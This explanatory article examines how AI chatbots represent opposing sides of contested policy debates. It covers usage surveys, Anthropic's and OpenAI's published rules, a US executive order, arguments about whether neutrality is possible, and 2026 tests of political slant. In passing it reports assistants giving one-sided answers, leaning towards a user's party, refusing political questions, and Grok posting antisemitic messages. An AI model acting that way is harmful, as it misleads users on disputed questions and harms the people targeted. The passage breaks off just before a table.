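# How AI assistants represent opposing sides of contested policy debates

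## What a chatbot does when it explains a policy dispute

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and search engines use the same technology to write short summaries above their links. People ask these tools about public policy. Many policy questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree on them because the evidence is unsettled, their values differ, or both. When someone asks a contested question, the assistant describes the disagreement, and its description may be the only one they read.

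Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether her city should allow apartment buildings on streets zoned for single houses. Planners call this upzoning, which means changing land-use rules to allow more or larger homes on a site. Even in a short answer, the chatbot has to choose which sides to name and which arguments to include for each. "Supporters and opponents" may be too few sides, since a homeowner and a tenant can both oppose a plan for reasons the other would reject. The chatbot may cite a study for one argument and introduce another with "some residents worry", which makes the two look unequal even at the same length. It may also explain why people hold their views, for instance by attributing opposition to concern about property values. Finally, it has to choose whether to make a recommendation.

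A chatbot's answer can favour one side without recommending it. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users ask the chatbot election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that two language models used to grade the answers found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 responses to requests for voting advice. With memory on, the answers still moved slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely differed.

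### How many people ask

In March 2026 the Polarization Research Lab, based at Dartmouth College, surveyed Americans about their use of AI. Few used it to understand politics directly, but nearly half occasionally used it for news, according to the Washington Post investigation *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026).

"Nearly half" is higher than the figures in other polls, though much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an August survey by the Pew Research Center in which 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, for a total of 35%, and the remaining 65%, which includes people who do not use the internet, never did. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes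 a May Gallup poll that comes closer to the Dartmouth figure. In that poll, 57% did not use AI for news at all, which leaves roughly four in ten who did, but only 7% relied on it a great deal or a fair amount. So a large minority of Americans have tried AI for news, but only a small minority depend on it. Worldwide, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The most common use was to ask a follow-up question about a story, which is often a request for the kind of explanation discussed here.

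Figures for politics vary even more. In April, 56% of the 1,000 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots for information about politics, so presumably just over 40% did at least occasionally. Yet Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Someone who once asked what a tariff does could count as a user in the first survey but not in the second. None of these polls specifically measured questions about policy disputes, and people might not think of a question about zoning as news or politics. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to Pew Research Center, and an unknown share of those searches involves contested questions.

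Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude's website and app touched on politics. That day was surely a peak. Most users with election questions wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. A ballot measure is often a contested policy question with no candidate or party label to guide voters.

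Many people also see AI accounts of policy without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Part of that rise may be due to people noticing the summaries more. Still, search summaries probably reach more people with policy questions than chatbots do.

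### The parts of a dispute

Some of the disagreement over the zoning question is about facts, such as whether new apartments bring down nearby rents. Some is about values, such as how much the wishes of current residents should count against the needs of people who cannot yet afford to live there. The parties also have interests, since an owner, a tenant and a builder each stand to gain or lose. They also have motives, which are the reasons that actually lead a particular person to take a side.

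Computational linguists make some of the same distinctions. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and distinguishes 15 overlapping concepts. A stance is a position on a specific target, such as being against upzoning. An ideology is a stable system of ideas that a group shares across many topics. An argument is a set of premises and a conclusion that explains why someone holds an opinion. These distinctions matter for the resident's question because an answer can report stances ("progressives tend to support this, conservatives tend to oppose it") without giving a single argument, so she learns which side each group takes but not why. She may also learn something false, since a person's ideology is a poor guide to their stance on any issue that cuts across party lines.

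If an answer omits a relevant factual claim or presents an open question as settled, it misinforms the resident, but she can correct the error by looking up the evidence.

An answer that omits values makes a disagreement about priorities look like a mistake by one side. The resident will conclude that the opponents have not read the research, and she will expect one more study to end the argument. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist, told Schaul that on most political questions people have to take the facts and then add their values. A chatbot can also make the opposite error and bring up values when the question is factual. If the resident asks whether rents fell after a city changed its rules, "It depends on what you value" is a poor reply because it makes evidence look irrelevant where it could help.

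Describing the interests at stake shows the resident who would bear the burden of each plan. Two plans might add the same number of homes but burden quite different people, and an account that mentions only the total hides this. Too much attention to interests is also misleading, because every argument starts to look like a cover for self-interest.

Motive attribution, which means stating why people hold a view rather than what arguments they give for it, carries the greatest risk for the least benefit. A wrong attribution misinforms the resident about her neighbours, and no study of rents will correct it. Such errors are easy to make because people who have an interest in an outcome may not be motivated by it. A homeowner whose house would lose value may in fact be thinking about traffic. Even a selfish motive does not make an argument unsound. The reader usually loses little if an answer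 leaves motives out. The exception is a documented motive, such as a campaign group's funding, which helps her decide how far to trust claims she cannot check herself.

Wording can favour one side even when an account includes all of these parts. Daffara and colleagues list signals of ideological slant that involve no open judgement. These include terms that only one side uses and sentences that conceal who did something, such as "mistakes were made". In a zoning dispute, "exclusionary" and "neighbourhood character" are both one-sided terms.

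### Where the content of an answer comes from

A language model, the system underneath a chatbot, generates text from statistical patterns it learned in training. Nobody at the company writes the answer to the zoning question, but developers influence it at several points, starting with the training text. They collect enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and choose what to keep. Arguments that people have written down often and well are probably easier for a model to reproduce than arguments made mainly aloud at council meetings. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* links the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots to the weight of Reddit and Wikipedia in their training text. That explanation is plausible, but the quizzes Brookings ran on seven chatbots could not test it.

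Developers then adjust the model using judgements about which answers are better. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Developers can also write down their preferences and have a model judge answers against the document, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that training on human ratings fits the model to an average preference and treats variation among people as noise. On a contested question, users need to hear about that variation. If most raters find one side's case more sensible, training can favour that side without anyone intending it.

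A third influence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Schaul used one that limited every answer to 30 words, which leaves very little room for an opposing case, that is, the reasons and evidence that people on the other side would give for their view. Anthropic objected that its chatbot normally has more space for context. The objection is fair, but the limit cannot explain everything. Under the same instruction, Google's model included both left-leaning and right-leaning positions in more than 90% of its answers, while 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments. That difference must come from somewhere other than the prompt, most likely from training. (OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.)

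Many assistants also search the web and feed the pages they find into the model along with the question. The choice of pages does not always determine the politics of the answer. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its responses placed it on the left in both political quizzes the researchers used. Its citations often had little to do with the question. The list of links under an answer is therefore weak evidence of where the content came from.

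These influences can conflict, and the result may depend on how someone asks. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave conservative responses to nearly every item when Brookings had it choose among fixed options. When Schaul asked it to write short answers in 2026, left-leaning arguments appeared 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model in the meantime, or the Post's system prompt may have replaced Gab's own instructions. Either way, a model's score on a political quiz is a poor guide to what it will write when a resident asks about apartments. An outsider who sees a lopsided answer can rarely tell which influence produced it.

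### What a fair account would look like

One standard for judging such explanations is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on his blog in 2011. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had claimed that liberals could explain conservative views accurately but conservatives could not do the same for liberal views. Caplan proposed checking this with a test modelled on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. In Caplan's version, a liberal answers questions as if he were a conservative, his answers are mixed with those of real conservatives, and he passes if conservative judges cannot pick him out. Applied to a chatbot, the test measures whether it can describe a view so that its holders would accept the description as their own.

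The test catches a common failure, which is summarising the opposing case in a way that only its critics would recognise. But it covers one view at a time, so an answer could describe two positions perfectly and omit a third. It also does not check facts, since people may accept a description of their view that repeats their own errors. An account of why people oppose apartments will fail the test if it is unflattering, even if it is true, and a false but flattering one may pass.

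The most useful definitions for the range of views come from Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is its Overton window, *W(x)*. They adapt the term from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model *M* has Overton pluralism if its output covers the whole window and nothing outside it, or *M(x) = W(x)*. Such a model would give the resident one answer that sets out every reasonable position on apartments.

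Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the resident asks how a tenants' union sees the plan, the reply should follow from that union's outlook. This risks stereotyping, since a broad label such as "homeowners" hides the differences among the people it covers. Distributional pluralism means that, over many replies, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of a city favours apartments and 40% opposes them, about 60 out of 100 separate replies should favour them. This helps a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is nearly useless to a resident who asks once, because she would get one side's view at random.

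Overton pluralism is thus the closest fit to her question, and researchers can measure it. They can survey people, group the replies into distinct views, drop those with too little support, and compare an answer with the resulting list. Suppose the list has six views and an answer contains four of them plus one that is not on it. The answer includes 67% of the reasonable views, and 80% of what it includes is reasonable. The first number measures coverage, the share of people's views or arguments that an answer includes. It doesn't measure how well the answer describes each view, which is what the ideological Turing test is for.

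The weak point is the word "reasonable", because under the definition above a claim can qualify through either evidence or popularity. Popularity is a sensible criterion for values, where there may be no other, but a bad one for claims of fact, because a widespread belief can be false. An answer that lists such a belief as one more reasonable view creates false balance, presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that answers state how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that the models of 2024 did this poorly. They also allow for further restrictions imposed from above, on grounds such as safety. In practice, the company that builds the assistant largely sets those restrictions and decides where the window ends.

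## The rules developers set for contested questions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow when a user raises a political question. Anthropic's rules appear in a constitution (a long description of the values and character it wants Claude to have), a set of traits it rewards during training, and a system prompt. OpenAI puts most of its rules in one document, the Model Spec. Both companies want an assistant that explains a dispute without volunteering an opinion on it. But both leave the model to judge whether a question is contested, and that judgement causes much of the difficulty.

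### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) contains the most specific list. The company says it aims for even-handedness, which means treating matched requests from opposite political sides with equal depth, engagement and quality. If the resident from the zoning example wants help with a letter supporting apartments and her neighbour wants one opposing them, Claude should write two equally good letters.

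Anthropic lists six behaviours it wants from Claude, two of which bear most directly on how it represents opposing sides. If a user asks, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough to pass the ideological Turing test. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent multiple perspectives. The other four are to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information, to be accurate and comprehensive on every topic, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to engage respectfully with a range of perspectives without unrequested judgement or persuasion.

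Because of the words "if asked", Claude has to meet that high standard only when someone requests the case for a view. If a resident asks whether her city should allow apartments, the looser rule about multiple perspectives applies, and it sets no standard for how well Claude describes each one. Only the general aim of equal depth counts against giving her a strong argument for apartments and a weak one against them.

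Anthropic builds these behaviours into the model partly through what it calls character training. Staff write descriptions of traits in the first person, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that match them more closely. The company has trained on political traits since early 2024 and has published seven examples. Most are about discussing issues fairly without taking partisan stances. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another lists abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice as subjects on which Claude gives information and perspectives instead of its own opinion. The list is illustrative and does not include housing, so the model has to infer which other subjects belong on it.

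Some of the traits are in tension with the list of behaviours. One rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. But the best case for a view is persuasive almost by definition, and Anthropic's own tests include requests for persuasive essays, so what the trait forbids depends mostly on the meaning of "unduly". In another trait, Claude holds that it is not its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. But if a resident has already made up her mind, the opposing case challenges her perspective. Anthropic presumably wants Claude to include that case without urging her to accept it. It is uncertain whether a model learns such a fine distinction from rewards, and a model that learned the trait too literally would leave the opposing case out.

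A third trait has Claude acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. This looks like a deliberate attempt at balance, which makes sense if the training text leans left. Someone who doubts that the text leans left could call the trait a tilt to the right. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

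The system prompt is the last layer. In 2025 Anthropic added the six behaviours to the prompt it uses on Claude.ai. The company found that the prompt's wording can make a substantial difference, though it does not call the method foolproof. The Claude.ai prompt does not apply when other businesses connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API). Anthropic lets these businesses configure the model to reflect their own values, as long as they respect its usage policy, so a campaign group could run a one-sided chatbot on Claude. Outside tests that use an API also miss the Claude.ai instructions. Schaul queried every model this way, with the newspaper's own system prompt, so Claude.ai's political instructions did not affect the results.

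In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses at several stages of training. Claude also draws on the document to write synthetic training data, so its wording can shape the model before any conversation begins. As of May 2026, its political passage repeated most of the 2025 list nearly word for word, with small changes. Anthropic now compares Claude's reticence to that of most professionals who deal with the public. The passage keeps the duty to make the best case on request but no longer mentions the ideological Turing test. It also moves the exception for operators, the companies that build products on Claude, from a footnote into the main text, where Claude "should generally accommodate" operators that want different defaults. Anthropic also acknowledges that what counts as appropriate on controversial subjects may vary across regions and cultures.

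Anthropic was still using system prompts to guide political answers in April 2026. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published that month, it promises answers that are comprehensive, accurate and balanced. It describes three layers as working together: the constitution sets out the principle, character training builds it into the model, and system prompts add explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai.

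Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Claude has to describe a policy or a candidate's position far more often than it has to decline to make a recommendation, so the rule against volunteering opinions probably matters less in practice than others, though it gets most of the public attention. Anthropic does not expect perfect compliance with its rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that no model from any provider is fully politically balanced in every reply.

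### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has rewritten its rules on this subject more than once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists two relevant defaults from the first Model Spec, from 2024: the model should assume an objective point of view, and it should not try to change anyone's mind. The second is harder to follow than it looks, because accurate information often changes minds. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a machine trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to keep them from changing their minds.

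In February 2025 OpenAI grouped its rules on contested questions under the principle "Seek the truth together". OpenAI said the model should help users make their own best decisions, as an assistant of high integrity would, and should not steer them with an agenda. The 2025 Spec kept the rule about an objective point of view and asked the model to give each perspective attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, rather than equal attention. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule that no topic is off limits. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI as calling a refusal to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda".

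"Objective" is still a vague instruction, and the company made it more concrete when it built a test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation** is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting her phrase "neighbourhood character" in scare quotes.
- **User escalation** is the opposite fault, in which the model picks up the stance in her question and amplifies it.
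- **Personal political expression** means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage** means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out where several legitimate ones exist, unless the user asked for one side only.
- **Political refusal** means declining a political question without a valid reason under the Spec.

OpenAI also wants the model to be equally objective regardless of a question's slant. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and factual grounding should stay neutral. OpenAI left a sizeable gap in its evaluation by excluding answers that use web search, reasoning that separate systems find and select the sources.

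OpenAI's rule about asymmetric coverage addresses a problem that even-handedness alone doesn't prevent. If a model gives one user a one-sided argument for apartments and another user an equally good one against them, it has been even-handed, but neither user has seen the opposing argument. OpenAI's rule applies to a single answer, which is all that most people read. Anthropic addresses the same problem by separately tracking whether Claude acknowledges opposing perspectives.

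OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the latest version of the Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and human agency overlap with much of "Seek the truth together". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that gives the resident the case for each side, and admits where the evidence on rents is limited, would serve both values.

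The change is probably smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command is essentially the same, with OpenAI's own rules ranking above a developer's instructions and a developer's above a user's. He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue while OpenAI still writes principles and rules of action. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. This matters for contested questions, where two values in the Spec can easily conflict.

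A new subsection, "consider context carefully", could affect political answers directly. It covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it. Suppose the resident mentioned last month that she owns a rental flat. An answer about zoning that focuses on landlords might be more useful to her, but it might also give her less of the tenants' case than a stranger would get. The Princeton study of ChatGPT before the midterms found a similar small shift towards users' own parties when memory was on. It is hard to see how a model can use context fully and also keep its coverage constant across users.

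OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The Spec is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than of ChatGPT's actual behavior.

### Google and xAI

Lauren Fine, a Google spokesperson, told Schaul that the company designs Gemini "to provide balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology", which is close to Anthropic's wording. But in the Post's test, Gemini's answers followed a both-sides format much more consistently than Claude's did, so companies with similar stated aims can produce quite different assistants.

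Elon Musk promotes Grok, the chatbot from xAI (now part of his company SpaceX), as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke". This standard differs from balance, because a truth-seeking model may reasonably give a verdict where a balanced one would describe two positions. The slogan offers little guidance on questions that depend on values. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders can see some of its instructions. In July 2025 the prompt included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X.

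### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It binds the heads of federal agencies and, through federal contracts, the companies that sell language models to the government. It does not regulate the answers the public gets from ChatGPT or Claude.

Under the order, agencies may buy only models built in line with two principles. The first is truth-seeking. On factual questions, a model should be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. Models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or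 ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and buy, issued guidance on contracts for language models. It told agencies to write the two principles into these contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy, technical summaries of the model and materials for its users. Users must also have a way to report bad outputs. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for non-compliance may have to pay for decommissioning the model.

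These rules do not give users a right to hear the opposing case. A federal employee who asks about a contested policy could get a one-sided answer even if the model's vendor has supplied every required document. The ban on building in judgements applies to intentional acts, so it does little about an unintended lean that comes from the training text. Developers may also include judgements that users can readily see, so a company can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing them.

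The order may still affect ordinary users. KnowTechie notes that changing a model's politics takes a lot of time and money, so companies tend to carry such changes over into their consumer products. Schaul reports that some Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. When Anthropic set out its approach in November 2025, Fortune (2025) presented the post as part of a fight over "woke AI", but the company denied that it was responding to the order. Anthropic was already training on political traits in early 2024, so its rules probably did not come from the order, but this is weaker evidence about why it publicised them that autumn.

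### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

The order and the companies' rules all assume that a model can be neutral, or at least close to it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a model cannot be neutral if neutrality means favouring no political viewpoint over any other.

Part of their argument is philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which are political commitments that some people reject. A moderate view is also a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even if a system were neutral, observers could not be confident that it was, because they cannot predict all the consequences of a decision or know the decision-maker's intentions.

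The rest of the argument is technical. Training text and human raters can introduce biases, and language models also generate text partly by chance, so a model might be neutral on average over a thousand answers about apartments and still give the resident a slanted one.

These are convincing arguments against perfect neutrality, but some answers are still less biased than others. The claim about silence is weaker for a chatbot than for a government. A state that stays out of a war may well help the stronger army, whereas a chatbot that explains both cases and recommends neither adds something the weaker side can use. Fisher and colleagues accept the general point. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

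They compare the eight techniques on five criteria. Utility means that users get helpful information, safety means that the technique avoids harm to the user and others, and clarity means that it is transparent and easy to interpret. Fairness means that it treats all viewpoints impartially, and user agency means that people are free to get the information they choose. In the formal definitions below, *M(x)* is the output of system *M* for question *x*, and *k* is a threshold the developer picks.

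| Technique | What happens | Formal definition | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | *M(x)* is empty | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | The distance between *M(x)* and the answer the user wants exceeds *k* | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | *M(x)* = {*y₁*, …, *yₘ*}, for *m* reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
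| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | *M(x)* = {*yᵢ*, *b(i)*}, where *b(i)* describes the bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives every user much the same answer | *M(x)* given user data *K* ≈ *M(x)* given user data *L* | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leaning | A user with bias *j* gets system *Mⱼ* | Safety, fairness |
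| System transparency | The developer describes the bias of the whole system | System *Mᵢ* comes with a description *B(i)* | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different leanings | The variance of *M₁(x)*, …, *Mₙ(x)* exceeds *k* | Safety, clarity |

Refusing to answer is safe, but it does not help someone who wants an answer. It can also do harm, for example if members of a minority cannot find out their legal rights. Refusal becomes a form of bias when a model refuses one side's requests more often than the other's, which is a good reason for OpenAI to count unjustified refusals as a fault.

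Avoidance, in which a model offers a related fact instead of an answer, gives the user a little more than a refusal does. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that schools serve children between certain ages, which is harmless but irritating. A more relevant fact can mislead, because if the model mentions that schools currently get 30%, some readers will take the figure as an endorsement.

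Reasonable pluralism is close to what Sorensen and colleagues defined as Overton pluralism, and Anthropic and OpenAI ask for roughly this on contested questions. It is hard to decide which views count as reasonable, and presenting them together risks false balance. A full list of views can also overwhelm the reader.

Output transparency lets a model give a slanted answer as long as it discloses the slant. This respects the user's freedom, but disclosing the slant does not remove its effect. The disclosure is also difficult to produce, because a model that examines its own answer for bias may amplify the bias, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no separate classifier built to detect political bias in answers.

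Uniform neutrality fails only one criterion, the fewest of the eight, but this result makes it look better than it is. The formal definition only compares the answers that different users receive, so a model that gave everyone the same left-leaning answer would pass. OpenAI's requirement that coverage should not vary with the slant of the question has the same limitation, so OpenAI also needs the rule against asymmetric coverage.

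The other three techniques work across many users or many systems. Schaul reports that in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a default "as neutral as possible" but saw personalisation as the real solution, since people disagree about what neutral means. His position was close to reflective neutrality, which has the drawback that each user hears mostly from their own side. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, wants something nearer to system transparency, with companies explaining the value systems behind their products. The published rules do this only in part, because they describe the values a company is aiming for, which is not quite the same as describing its model's bias. The third technique, diversity, depends on people using more than one system. Grok and Gab's Arya add some variety to the market, but a resident who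 asks only one of them gets no benefit from the others.

Developers can combine these techniques and choose among them by context. One way to choose is with a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect and reproduce. It easily handles questions like "Where can I vote?" but is too rigid for subtler ones, and it reflects its designers' biases.

Stray's proposal, which he calls maximum equal approval, avoids some of these problems by asking the people involved. He defines a good answer on a controversial topic as one that an equal percentage of each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Suppose 80% of the supporters of apartments and 50% of the opponents approve of one answer, while 65% of each group approves of another. Stray's rule favours the second, and an answer with 75% approval on both sides would be better still.

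This is much easier to test than "objectivity", a word that Stray considers too incoherent to be useful. He also rejects accuracy as a sufficient standard, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. But his rule works badly when one side is harder to satisfy. If no honest answer could win over more than half of the opponents, strict equality would require making the answer worse until it pleased only half of the supporters too, which would benefit nobody. Someone also has to list the sides before anyone can be polled.

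It is unclear whether users want neutrality. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. But in the study behind the Post's questions, Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall asked 10,000 Americans to judge AI answers for slant and found that they preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can value a fair account when comparing answers and still enjoy agreement in an ordinary conversation. Hall's result is more relevant to a company deciding how its model should explain policy by default.

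### Which questions deserve two sides

These rules apply only after someone has decided that a question is contested. Anthropic treats a question as contested when it lacks empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI does so when multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. Neither test specifies whose agreement counts. Experts may agree on a question that divides the public, and a question settled in one country may be contested in another.

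The usual objection to two-sided answers is that they create false balance. A chatbot misinforms someone who asks whether the earth is warming if it gives equal space to people who deny it. In response, Hall told Schaul that most political questions depend partly on values and so have no known answer, unlike a question about the speed of light.

Each point is right about a different part of an answer. An answer to the zoning question can be as firm about rents as the evidence allows and still present both sides on how much current residents' wishes should count.

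The Post's test included a harder case: whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest.

Most people would find it disturbing to see conquest presented as one of two respectable options. A war for resources might well bring in resources, but people reject it because they think it is wrong to kill and subjugate others for gain. That is a value judgement, so the false-balance objection, which is usually about evidence, does not address the main problem. Hall's reply explains why values make many questions contested, but not why every position that someone could defend with values belongs in the answer. Distinguishing facts from values is therefore not enough for a developer to decide which positions to leave out.

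"Neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about," Budak told Schaul. She worries more about the harm that AI answers could do, especially to people who are already vulnerable. Concern about harm gives a clear reason to treat the two positions on conquest differently, because the people who would suffer most live in the territory to be conquered and have no part in the conversation. Harm is a less reliable guide elsewhere, because both sides of many disputes claim to be preventing it. Opponents of new apartments may warn about displaced tenants, while supporters point to families who cannot find a home. A developer that filtered views by harm would have to decide which of those warnings to believe, and would therefore take a side in the dispute.

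Hall leans towards Gemini's approach. He was surprised that the other leading chatbots had not become as neutral, and he thinks people like a model that tries to describe all the arguments. There is a practical case for his view even on conquest, because a student who wants to understand historical wars for territory and resources needs to know how their defenders justified them. Anthropic's rules offer a sensible way to handle this, since Claude can make the case for most viewpoints when asked but need not include every such case by default. An unprompted answer could explain that international law forbids wars of conquest and that the idea has little moral support, and leave the arguments in its favour for users who want them. The Post's 30-word limit left almost no room for that explanation, so part of the apparent equality in Gemini's answer may come from the format.

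That solution depends on the model recognising a consensus correctly. A model that is allowed to leave out the argument for conquest can also mistakenly leave out one side of a question that is still contested. In the same test, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades according to Gallup polls. That support makes the question clearly contested in the United States, whether or not the death penalty is right, so under OpenAI's own rules an American who asked about it should have seen both cases.

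When it is unclear whether an answer should include the opposing case, developers therefore have to choose between a rule that will occasionally make an idea like conquest seem legitimate and one that will hide real disagreements. The Post's results suggest that hiding disagreements is much more common, since most of its questions concerned ordinary disputes such as taxes, health care and the electoral college. For such questions, including both cases is the better default, provided the answer also makes clear how much evidence and support each one has.

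## How often an answer includes the opposing case

Estimates of how often assistants include the opposing case vary widely, even for a single model. Two 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used questions from the same list. In one, 43% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. In the other, which had no length limit and left out questions with too little support on one side, none did. Most of the variation comes from differences in the tests' questions and scoring. Some researchers check whether one answer contains both sides, some compare the answers to two mirrored requests, and others ask the public whether an answer seems slanted. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

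### The Washington Post test

In Schaul's June 2026 test for the Washington Post, the newspaper put 30 questions to six models and labelled each answer by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave one answer with only right-leaning arguments, which leaves about 17% with both.

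Each model gave 30 answers, so a single answer changes a model's percentage by more than three points. Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, which is not a meaningful difference, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

Grok was also more one-sided than its left-only share suggests. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that The Decoder suspects xAI deliberately engineered. Since GPT-5.5 gave one right-only answer, Grok must have given at least two, so at most 53% of its answers included both sides. A model that omits the left's case on some questions and the right's on others may look balanced on average, even though each of those answers gives the user only one side.

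The Post's labels seem reliable. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 replication posted on the forum LessWrong, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol relabel the Post's 180 answers, and only two labels differed. The replication also got similar results for GPT-5.5 and Claude when it used the Post's instructions. OpenAI had told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, probably because it tested its model under different conditions.

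The test conditions greatly affect the results. Besides limiting answers to 30 words, the Post's system prompt told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out any mention of the prompt and not give "the essay" a title. The replication removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions it classified as fringe. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

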